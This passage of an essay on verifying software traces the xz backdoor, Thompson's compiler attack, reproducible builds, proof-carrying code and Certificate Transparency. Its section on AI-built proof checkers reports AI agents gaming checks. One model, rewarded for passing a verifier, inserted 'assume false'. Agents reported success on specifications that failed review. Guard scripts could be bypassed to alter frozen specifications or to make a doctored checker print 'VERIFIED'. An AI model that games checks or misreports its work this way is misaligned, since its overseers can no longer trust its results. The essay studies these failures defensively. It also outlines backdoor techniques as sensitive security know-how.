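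Fedora's developers had already seen symptoms on 4 March, when a memory-checking tool began reporting errors caused by the backdoor's entry point. Tan published a false fix, then repaired the backdoor while claiming to update the test files, and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Cox calls the false fix "a misdirection, but an effective one". Tan's good record as a maintainer probably helped it succeed.

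The backdoored versions were in Debian's development branches for about a month, and reached Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta. Few ordinary servers ran any of these, and Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor. It could have spread much further, because on the day Freund raised the alarm, Tan was asking Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1, less than a month before Ubuntu's next long-term release. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, though only systems with the modified OpenSSH were open to this attack.

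### What a good record is evidence of

Tan's patches were good evidence that Tan could program and was willing to do dull work, but they gave little evidence of Tan's intentions, because a patient attacker would have sent the same patches.

A volunteer with a long record can be more likely to be an attacker than a new one. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 new volunteers is an attacker, and that after two years 5 per cent of honest volunteers are still contributing, compared with half of the attackers, since someone is probably paying them. About 1 in 1,000 of the remaining volunteers is then an attacker, ten times the original share. Projects are right to value a long record, because it screens out vandals and incompetents, who are far more common than patient attackers, but they should still examine the code of contributors who have one.

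In Schneider's terms, reputation gives trust an axiomatic basis, because none of the evidence comes from the software itself. Some proposed remedies have the same basis. Debian requires prospective package maintainers to meet existing ones in person and show identification, and Lins and colleagues discuss requiring digital proof of identity before anyone becomes a maintainer. That would make it harder to invent a person like Jia Tan, but an attacker could still steal an identity or bribe an honest maintainer. Requiring a second person to approve each change is better, because that person has to look at the code. However, it would have done little to protect xz if the second person had been Collin, who was exhausted, or another false identity created by the attacker.

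### Thompson's compiler

Forty years earlier, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described an attack that reading the source code could not reveal. He did so in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. A *compiler* translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. It is itself a program, and an earlier version often compiles the next one.

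A compiled compiler can therefore contain information that is no longer in its source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the harmless example of a vertical tab, which is character number 11. A programmer writes the number into the compiler's source, compiles it, and then replaces the number in the source with the symbol for a vertical tab. The compiled version already translates the symbol to 11, so every later version built from it does too. Thompson used the same principle for the attack.

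1. He changed the compiler's source so that it would recognize the Unix login program and miscompile it. The resulting login program accepted each user's own password and also one that Thompson knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. So he added a second change, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
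4. He removed both changes from the source.

After that, compiling the compiler's clean source produced a compromised compiler, which compiled the login program's clean source into a compromised login program.

Thompson tried this on colleagues, though the compiler never left the company. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The victims noticed and tinkered with the compiler until the trick stopped working. Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found. Like the xz backdoor, it failed because its author had overlooked a side effect, and defenders cannot count on such mistakes.

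Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and the lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. He was right that reading source code is not enough. But no one can write all their own software, and trusting the people who wrote it is a poor substitute, since that trust let Tan in.

### Reproducible builds

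One answer is to use *reproducible* builds to check that a program came from its published source. A build is reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same file, bit for bit.

1. The distributor publishes the package along with a record of the source, the tools and the settings it used.
2. Somebody independent repeats the build from that record.
3. They compare the two files. If a single bit differs, they investigate.

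Most differences have innocent causes. Many programs include the time of the build, for example, or list files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers have to remove these differences one by one, or a real attack would be lost among the false alarms. To remove differences in build time, they typically take the date from the source instead of the clock.

A match between the rebuilt package and the distributed one shows that the package came from the stated source and tools, and that nobody tampered with it on the distributor's machine. This comparison would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, in which the intruders altered the company's program during the build. A match does not show that the source is harmless, and it is only reliable if the rebuilder's tools are uncompromised. If the distributor and the rebuilder both use Thompson's compiler, they will get identical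 compromised files.

### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a way to test the compiler itself, based on an idea from the programmer Henry Spencer. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses a second compiler to check the suspect one, called A. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the program that A produces when it compiles its own source code.

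1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. Call the result B. Its machine code will look nothing like A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should behave as A's source dictates.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden changes, then A and B are two translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input, and C will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, C will lack them and the two files will differ, because the changes were in neither the source nor T.

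Wheeler formally proved that the method works if its assumptions hold, and had a second program check the proof. He also tested the method on four compilers, including GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, and a small one he had corrupted himself.

The test assumes that A's build is reproducible, since otherwise an uncorrupted compiler could fail, and that T contains nothing that would interfere with this particular test. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, so the test requires much less trust in T than using it for everything would. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to corrupt A and T in matching ways, but the defender can choose T after the attack or write a new one.

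In practice the second compiler may not be very independent. The developers of a small compiler called GNU Mes got identical files from three Linux distributions, but all three used versions of GCC. Wheeler points out that this gives only limited extra confidence.

If the compiler passes the test, people can learn what it does by reading its source. Someone still has to read that source, and the test usually won't reveal unwelcome behaviour that the maker deliberately put there. The test also doesn't cover the processor that runs the compiler, where a single employee at a chip factory could plant a flaw.

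Wheeler's view is more useful than Thompson's. He argues that everyone has to trust others, and that Thompson's attack was a problem because nobody had a practical way to check for it. He recommends "trust, but verify", though a user who tests the compiler before running anything it has produced is verifying first.

### How widely people use these checks

Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has blocked packages that fail a reproducible-build check from entering *testing*, the branch that will become Debian 14, according to *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026). *Bits from the release team* (Debian, 2026) specifies that the block applies to new packages and to existing ones that are no longer reproducible, so a package that was already in testing and never passed can stay. The release team can also make exceptions, and it made one in November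 for part of a compiler toolkit, according to a Debian log (2026).

The rule depends on reproduce.debian.net, a service that volunteers introduced over the preceding year, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). Debian's older tests mostly built a package twice and compared the results. The new service tries to recreate the packages that Debian distributes, so its results apply to the copies that users install.

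Debian is unusually strict, but other projects do similar checks. The developers of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, let anyone reproduce its whole disk image. Phone apps are harder to check. Telegram publishes instructions for reproducing its apps, but Apple encrypts the apps in its store, so an iPhone user cannot easily extract the file for comparison. Companies have been slower to see the benefit. In interviews that Simon Butler and colleagues published in 2022, businesses regarded reproducible builds as a sign of quality but saw no tangible commercial value in them.

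Signed build records require less work. A build service signs a statement of which source and instructions it used to make a package, and the user's software can check the signature. The record shows where a package came from if the service's operators are honest and have kept its signing key safe. npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, began accepting such records in 2023, and PyPI, its Python equivalent, did so in 2024. Both made them optional at first, so a missing record was no reason to reject a package.

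### Which checks would have caught xz

| Check | Result for xz |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding Debian's package from the same tarball | Almost certainly a match, because the rebuild would include the backdoor too |
| Diverse double-compiling | A pass, because the compiler was honest |
| A maintainer's signature on the tarball | Valid, because Tan was a maintainer |
| A record showing that a service built the tarball from the repository | Tan could not have supplied one for the altered tarball |
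| Building from the repository and from the tarball, then comparing | A mismatch on the systems that the backdoor targeted |

Debian's new rule would not have stopped the attack. Lins and colleagues write that a reproducible build "does not help" if the tarball is compromised.

Julien Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, tried the comparison in the last row and described the results in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025). He first built the compromised version from both the tarball and the repository on an unmodified NixOS system. The results matched, because the backdoor installed itself only in Debian and Fedora types of package. When he changed a setting so that the build looked like one of those, the library from the tarball was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The method therefore works only if somebody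 runs it on a system the attacker is targeting. It does ignore harmless differences between the tarball and the repository, which would otherwise cause constant false alarms.

Researchers have also built tools that look for suspicious behaviour. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes one that prohibits the compiling step from opening test files. It flagged exactly the two files that hid the backdoor, although the researchers already knew which rule to write. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the library before and after the attack and correctly classified the new version as malicious. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-5's training data probably included descriptions of the xz backdoor.

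Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, tested a more general tool on backdoors other than the one in xz. The tool fuzzes each new version of a program for ten minutes and looks for behaviour that is unusual for that version and absent from the one before. It detected backdoors in 90 per cent of runs on individual changes and 83 per cent of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2 per cent of runs on harmless changes and 4.3 per cent of runs on harmless releases. One of the backdoors opened when a username contained ":)", which a fuzzer can produce by chance. The xz backdoor opened only for the holder of a secret key, which a fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing.

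Building everything from the repository would have left out the script Tan hid in the release tarball, but Debian's developers disagreed about whether it would have stopped the attack. In the Debian mailing list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that Tan would have put the script in the repository as well. Another developer replied that more people build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed it there. Tan apparently thought so too, having taken some trouble to keep the script out of the repository.

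## Proofs that a computer checks before anyone relies on them

Linux distributions accepted xz largely because its maintainer had a good record. The purest form of "verify then trust" lets people use software from a supplier they do not trust at all. The supplier sends a mathematical proof that the software has a certain property, and a small program on the user's computer checks the proof before the software runs. If the check succeeds, the supplier's motives no longer matter for that property.

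### Code that carries its own proof

The classic account of the method is George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Necula and Lee had already proposed it for the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). One use they described was the packet filter, a short program that picks out the network traffic an application needs. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but a malicious program there could read or overwrite anything. Many systems therefore made people write filters in a restricted language and checked every memory access while the filter ran, which was slow.

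Proof-carrying code moves the checking to before the filter runs. Suppose, for illustration, that every packet has at least 64 bytes, numbered from 0.

1. **Safety policy.** The kernel's designers publish the rules that outside code must obey. Here, a filter may read only bytes 0 to 63 of the packet.
2. **Code.** The supplier writes a filter in any way they like, including hand-tuned machine code. This one reads bytes 12 and 13.
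3. **Proof.** The supplier works out a formula, the *verification condition*, whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy. In this case it is "12 and 13 are both less than 64". The supplier proves it and attaches the proof to the code.
4. **Check.** The kernel works out the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
5. **Execution.** The kernel runs the filter as often as it likes without further checks.

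The kernel has to work out the formula itself, because otherwise a supplier could attach a valid proof of something else. This also protects against tampering. If somebody changes the filter to read byte 500, the formula becomes "500 is less than 64", which nobody can prove. If they change it to read byte 20 and attach a suitable proof, the kernel accepts it, but the safety policy allows reading byte 20. Necula therefore describes tampering as "either detected or harmless", though "harmless" here means only that the filter obeys the safety policy. A filter that reads the wrong byte may still deliver the wrong packets.

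The filters in Necula's experiments ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters written in the restricted language, and checking their proofs took negligible time. Necula also compared the method with digital signatures, which show only who produced the code. Someone whose signature is trusted can still make mistakes or act maliciously, as Jia Tan did.

Producing the proof is the difficult part. Necula's examples were short, and he doubted that his method of proving properties of finished programs would scale to realistic ones. He hoped that compilers would eventually generate the proofs as they translated the code.

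### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Schneider notes in a Communications of the ACM column that the time needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. A small puzzle shows why finding a proof can be much harder. Suppose a host wants a guest list that meets four conditions.

1. Ann comes or Ben comes (or both).
2. Ann comes or Ben stays away.
3. Ann stays away or Ben comes.
4. Ann stays away or Ben stays away.

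Inviting both would satisfy the first three conditions, as anyone could confirm by reading them, but no guest list satisfies all four. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives the two-step proof in symbols.

- Ann must come. If she stayed away, condition 1 would require Ben to come and condition 2 would require him to stay away.
- But if Ann comes, condition 3 requires Ben to come and condition 4 requires him to stay away. So there is no solution.

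Each step names the conditions it uses, so a checker doesn't have to search for them. With two guests, the host could try all four possible lists, but the number of lists doubles with each extra guest. For 300 guests there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible lists, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking one proposed list against 1,000 conditions that each mention three guests takes at most 3,000 look-ups.

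A program that settles such questions is called a *solver*. People can check a solution directly, but if the solver reports that none exists, they have nothing to inspect unless it also supplies a proof. In security, the reassuring answer is usually that no solution exists, for example that there is no attack path. A computer can check proofs that are far too long for a person to read, and some of those that Philipp tested took up 4.6 gigabytes.

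### Checkers that are themselves checked

Even a simple checker can be wrong. Philipp, of the German security company secunet, found defects in three existing ones. One accepted the conclusion "there is no solution" with no supporting steps. Another read −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat a number with a leading zero as base eight. It then reported a contradiction between two unrelated conditions.

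Philipp had AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, build new checkers and prove them correct, without trusting either the agents or the solvers. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. Distrusting the agents was sensible because, in earlier research, a model rewarded for passing a verification tool had learned to insert the instruction "assume false", from which anything follows.

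1. Agents wrote a *specification* of what the checker had to guarantee, mainly that if it accepts a proof, the problem really has no solution. A human reviewed whether this was what was meant, while other agents looked for counterexamples.
2. The system then froze the specification, so that the agents building the checker could not weaken it to make their job easier.
3. Agents wrote a checker and a proof of its correctness in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step.
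4. Other agents wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust, and proved it correct with a tool called Verus.
5. A separate agent rebuilt everything from scratch and reran the tests, because an agent's evidence about its own work did not count.

Step 4 was circular because the fast checkers were meant to check z3, the solver that Verus had relied on to verify them. z3 has had dozens of bugs of the kind that produce false proofs. The agents modified it to supply a proof with each answer, then ran the checkers on all 3,726 answers that Verus had used in verifying 20 programs, including the fast checkers themselves. All of the answers passed. The slower checkers avoided the circularity because they came from Isabelle and did not depend on Verus.

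The verified checker for puzzles like the guest list was about as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread, and with eight threads it took 38 per cent of the time. It was also about eight times as fast as an earlier verified checker whose guarantee, unlike the new one's, extends to its machine code. Checking all 3,726 answers took about 22 minutes on a laptop, slightly less than Verus had taken to verify the programs.

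We cannot tell from these results how well the method would work on other people's software. Three of the 20 programs were the checkers, and the rest were small examples from Philipp's own tutorial or ones an agent had written to explore Verus.

The agents' own tests were poor evidence. One specification failed four of its six reviews, and the software it described had reported complete success every time. Philipp also planted defects to see which safeguards would catch them. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary scripts that enforced the rules failed in six ways. For example, they stopped an agent from changing a frozen specification in an editor but not with a one-line system command. They also let through a doctored checker that could print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. Philipp fixed these gaps, and the same attacks failed when repeated, but new attacks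 might still succeed.

The paper lists what users of the checkers still have to trust:

- Isabelle's core, and the compilers that turn the checkers into machine code, which could in principle hide an attack like Thompson's.
- The part of Verus that translates Rust into logic. It has three known bugs that let false claims through, though the checkers avoid the features involved.
- The code that reads the problem and prints the verdict. No human has read the parts that interpret the input files.
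- The scripts that protect the specifications. They run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that set out to disable them might succeed.
- The specifications themselves.

Much must still be trusted, but most of it is easier to examine than what it replaced. A human had to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, while the agents wrote nearly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust. The main exception is the agents' shared weaknesses. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, so a reviewing agent could easily miss a mistake that the writing agent had made.

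### A large trial in mathematics

Mathematicians also take a great deal on trust, because nobody can personally verify every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". One remedy is Lean, a proof assistant in which people write theorems and proofs as code. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) explains that the program has a small trusted core and that other programs can check its proofs independently. Independent checks are useful because Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through.

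Until recently, writing such proofs was very slow. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days to produce.

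The biggest trial came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. OpenAI had warned that results without such code might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

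This is very weak statistical evidence that the code works. There was only one underlying mistake, and since 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no code, it had about an even chance of being among them anyway. The better reason for confidence is that Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if somebody had tried to write it out in full.

Readers who examined the manuscripts with Lean code found that the code did not always cover the main result. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13 per cent) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary within the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could have wrongly assumed that its main theorem had been checked. In mid-November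 many of the results had not yet had the further tests that Xena recommends for AI-written code, though Xena saw no reason to expect them to fail.

Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, so he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Because Anthropic supplied the machine, this check was not fully independent, but anyone with a big enough computer can repeat it.

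Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. One campaign group called it a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Others have adopted the tools. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into code could do "lasting damage".

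### Whether the statement is the right one

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is what they meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. In this version, no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

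This mistake would come to light as soon as somebody tried to prove the theorem, because there is no proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but is not the one intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Philipp found a clear case with a new solver called Sundance. The input was a short script about a whole number *x*:

1. Open a temporary block.
2. Assume that *x* = 1.
3. Close the block, which discards the assumption.
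4. Assume that *x* = 2.
5. Ask whether any value of *x* fits.

The right answer is yes, since *x* can be 2. But Sundance ignored the commands that opened and closed the block, so it kept both assumptions. It reported that no value fits and supplied a proof that *x* cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof because it was valid, although it was about the wrong problem.

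The remedy, which Necula used in 1997, is for the checker's side to work out from the original input what needs proving. Philipp's more elaborate checkers do this. But this doesn't help if the input is wrong or incomplete. The specification for Philipp's own checker requires only that it never accept a bad proof, so a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it.

A two-line statement is easy to read carefully, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means. Some of them define the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. For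 him, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

A proof that passes the check is evidence that the definitions are correct, because a random slip in a definition would usually make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it gives little protection against a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove. An AI system that writes both the definitions and the proof, and keeps revising until the proof passes, may be more likely to end up with slips of this kind.

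It therefore matters who writes the statement, and when. In proof-carrying code, the party at risk publishes the rules before the supplier writes anything. Mathematicians can similarly agree on the formal statement of an open problem before anybody tries to prove it. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of such statements. Somebody has proposed adding the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, although its statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. For many other tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint, nobody knows how to state success formally, so a proof cannot be used to check the work.

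## Web certificates and when checking afterwards is enough

A proof checker can verify a property of a program before the program runs, but nobody can prove mathematically that a website belongs to a particular bank. A browser also has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to trust a site, often one its user has never visited. Browsers therefore rely on companies called *certificate authorities* to vouch for websites. After a serious breach at one of these companies in 2011, engineers built a public record of the certificates the authorities sign, so that others can catch errors and abuse afterwards.

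### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

A *certificate* is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. The owner of example.com gets and uses one roughly as follows.

1. The owner generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to an authority.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls example.com. It may ask for a certain file on the site, or a certain entry in its records in the *domain name system* (DNS), the internet's address book.
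3. The authority signs a certificate containing the site's name, its public key and an expiry date.
4. When somebody visits the site, the server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The browser checks the name and the date, and checks that the signature leads back to an authority on its list of accepted ones, the *root store*. There is usually an *intermediate* certificate in between, which the authority uses for everyday signing.

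The root store comes with the browser or the operating system, so few people have chosen any of the authorities in it. Browser makers have evidence about these authorities. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a full audit of each authority at least once a year, and Google can remove one that breaks the rules. But the browser has no independent evidence about the particular certificate it receives.

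Any authority on the list can normally vouch for any site. The internet company Cloudflare wrote in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture among notaries and also issued certificates for the Dutch government. An independent auditor examined it every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The security company Fox-IT investigated the 2011 breach for the Dutch government, and its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), gives this chronology.

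| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder gets into DigiNotar's web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that issues certificates |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificates, including one for Google's sites |
| 19 July | Staff repair a broken routine test, which reveals certificates missing from the company's records. They revoke the ones they can find |
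| 4 August | Large-scale use of the Google certificate begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The investigators identified 531 false certificates, covering 53 names including Facebook, Skype and the CIA, and thought there were probably more. The attackers probably planted false entries in DNS servers, so that people who typed Google's address reached an impostor site with a certificate their browsers accepted. Requests to check the Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, and about 95 per cent of the requests came from Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because people can share an address or use several. The attackers could probably read the victims' email, and could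 then have used it to reset their passwords on other services.

DigiNotar's staff took nine days to notice the first false certificates, but the public learned of the false certificate for Google only after 49 days. It was discovered because Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, a protection most other websites lacked.

Two features of DigiNotar's systems made the false certificates hard to find. The company kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled and had tampered with, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out an attack. Also, when a browser checked whether a certificate was still valid, DigiNotar's server returned "good" even for serial numbers the company had no record of issuing, as was standard practice. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, the company began rejecting every certificate it didn't recognize.

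### Making every certificate public

According to Cloudflare, the DigiNotar breach motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. Browsers still rely on the authorities, and the logs don't stop an authority from signing a false certificate. But Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs let the people named in a certificate find out about it.

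1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is a promise to add the certificate to its public list within a fixed time.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it has too few timestamps. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, from at least two different log operators.
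5. Website owners, or companies they hire, watch the logs for certificates in their names. If they find one they didn't ask for, they can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to block it.

This system combines both slogans. Before connecting, the browser verifies only that someone else will be able to check the certificate later. Chrome stops requiring timestamps if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of recognized logs, because an old copy could otherwise reject genuine certificates with timestamps from newer logs.

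### Proving that a certificate is in the log

A log can hold many millions of certificates, too many to download just to find one. Logs therefore use a *hash function*, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

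Suppose a log holds eight certificates. It hashes each one, giving hashes A to H. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash remains, the *root*. All these hashes together form a *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle.

```
                  root
             /            \
         ABCD              EFGH
        /    \            /    \
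      AB      CD        EF      GH
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

The log signs the root and publishes it. To prove that the third certificate is in the tree, it supplies only three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The person checking combines these with the certificate's own hash to recompute the root, then compares the result with the signed root.

1. Hash the certificate itself to get C.
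2. Combine C with D to get CD.
3. Combine AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Combine ABCD with EFGH, and compare the result with the published root.

If they match, the certificate is in the tree. To fake a match, the log's operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do. Three hashes are enough because D stands for one other certificate, AB for two and EFGH for four, so together with C they account for all eight. Each extra hash doubles the number of certificates a proof can cover, so about a million certificates need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and about a billion need 30.

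The same tree can show that the log is *append-only*, meaning that its operator has added certificates but never changed or removed any. Suppose somebody saved the root, ABCD, when the log held only the first four certificates. Once the log has grown to eight, the operator supplies the hash EFGH, and combining it with the saved ABCD should give the new root. If the operator had deleted the second certificate, the result would not match the new root. Someone who saved the root when the log held six certificates needs the three hashes ABCD, EF and GH. The first two must reproduce the old root, and all three together must give the new one.

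These proofs don't remove the need to trust the logs. Waiting for a proof would slow page loading, so browsers normally accept the timestamp and leave the proof for later. A dishonest log could sign a timestamp and never add the certificate. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes how Google checks for this by collecting timestamps from consenting Chrome users and verifying that the certificates are in the logs. A log could also show one version of its tree to the public and another to its victims. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their standard doesn't solve this. Chrome's requirement of two log operators helps because an attacker would need both to cooperate.

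### What the logs have exposed

Cloudflare runs a DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Fina said they were for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong address. It also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare can't confirm this. Cloudflare found no sign of abuse. By default, Chrome, Firefox and Apple devices didn't accept Fina's certificates, but Microsoft software did.

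All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first. It missed them even though it operates logs itself and offers customers a service that watches them. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It had too many certificates to review by hand and no adequate filter. And it had not switched the alerts on for all its domains because they were so noisy. Outsiders reported the certificates through its official channel, but staff misjudged the first two reports. A post on a public mailing list finally got the company's attention. Publishing evidence is of little use if nobody reads it, but because these logs were public, outsiders could find the certificates that Cloudflare had missed.

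In autumn 2026 attackers got past the check that certificate authorities make before issuing a certificate. They took over the companies that run the national domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as), and changed the DNS records of sites under those domains. If an authority had asked them to prove control of a Google domain, they could have done so, because they did control it at that moment. Google therefore saw no reason to blame the authorities, according to *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (Markovic, 2026). *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) reports that after blocking the certificates for its own sites, Google searched the logs for other victims and found several large brands. The logs showed 32 unauthorized certificates in total, according to CircleID's *DNS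 Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Google could not guarantee that it had found them all, since only a site's owner knows for certain which certificates it asked for.

Google advises domain owners to watch the logs for all their domains and to publish a DNS record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for them. This record helps against a careless authority, but an attacker who controls the DNS records can change it.

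The logs were most useful in a case where they contained nothing. On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne showed browser makers that he had the private keys to eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. With any one of them, an attacker could have impersonated any website. The company had generated the keys so badly that anyone could work them out from the public certificates. Helme (2026) reports in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that one private key was the number 4, and others were 56 and 115.

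The keys had been exposed since April 2025. Chrome's rules require yearly audits, so at least one should have taken place since then. But the logs had no certificates from these intermediates, and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) concludes that nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require logging, such as Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari. The absence of entries was good evidence because browsers would have rejected any unlogged certificate and the logs belonged to other organizations, unlike the log at DigiNotar, which the intruder could edit.

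Much other software, including many programs that fetch data without a browser, doesn't require certificates to be logged, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it. This software also took longer to protect. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on the day of the report, but many other programs needed an update.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Until recently an authority could leave a certificate out of the logs, though Chrome would then reject it. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome has required the authorities it accepts to log the draft of every web certificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert, a large authority, stopped letting customers opt out of logging on 1 June. The new rule mainly helps users of software that doesn't look for timestamps, because certificates meant only for that software should now be public too. It can't stop an intruder who has stolen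 an authority's keys from issuing certificates without logging them.

The logs are also becoming cheaper and faster. A newer design, the *static* log, stores its tree as ordinary files that are easy to copy. Feisty Duck, a security publisher, puts the cost of running the first static log at about $10,000 a year. Under the rules in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, a static log must add a certificate within one minute of promising to do so, while older logs typically had 24 hours. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, decided to move entirely to the new design and planned to shut down its older logs in February 2026 (Aas (2025), *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). By November 2025, adoption was quick enough for Chrome's team to propose dropping its requirement that each certificate have a timestamp from an older log (DeBlasio (2025), *Discussion*).

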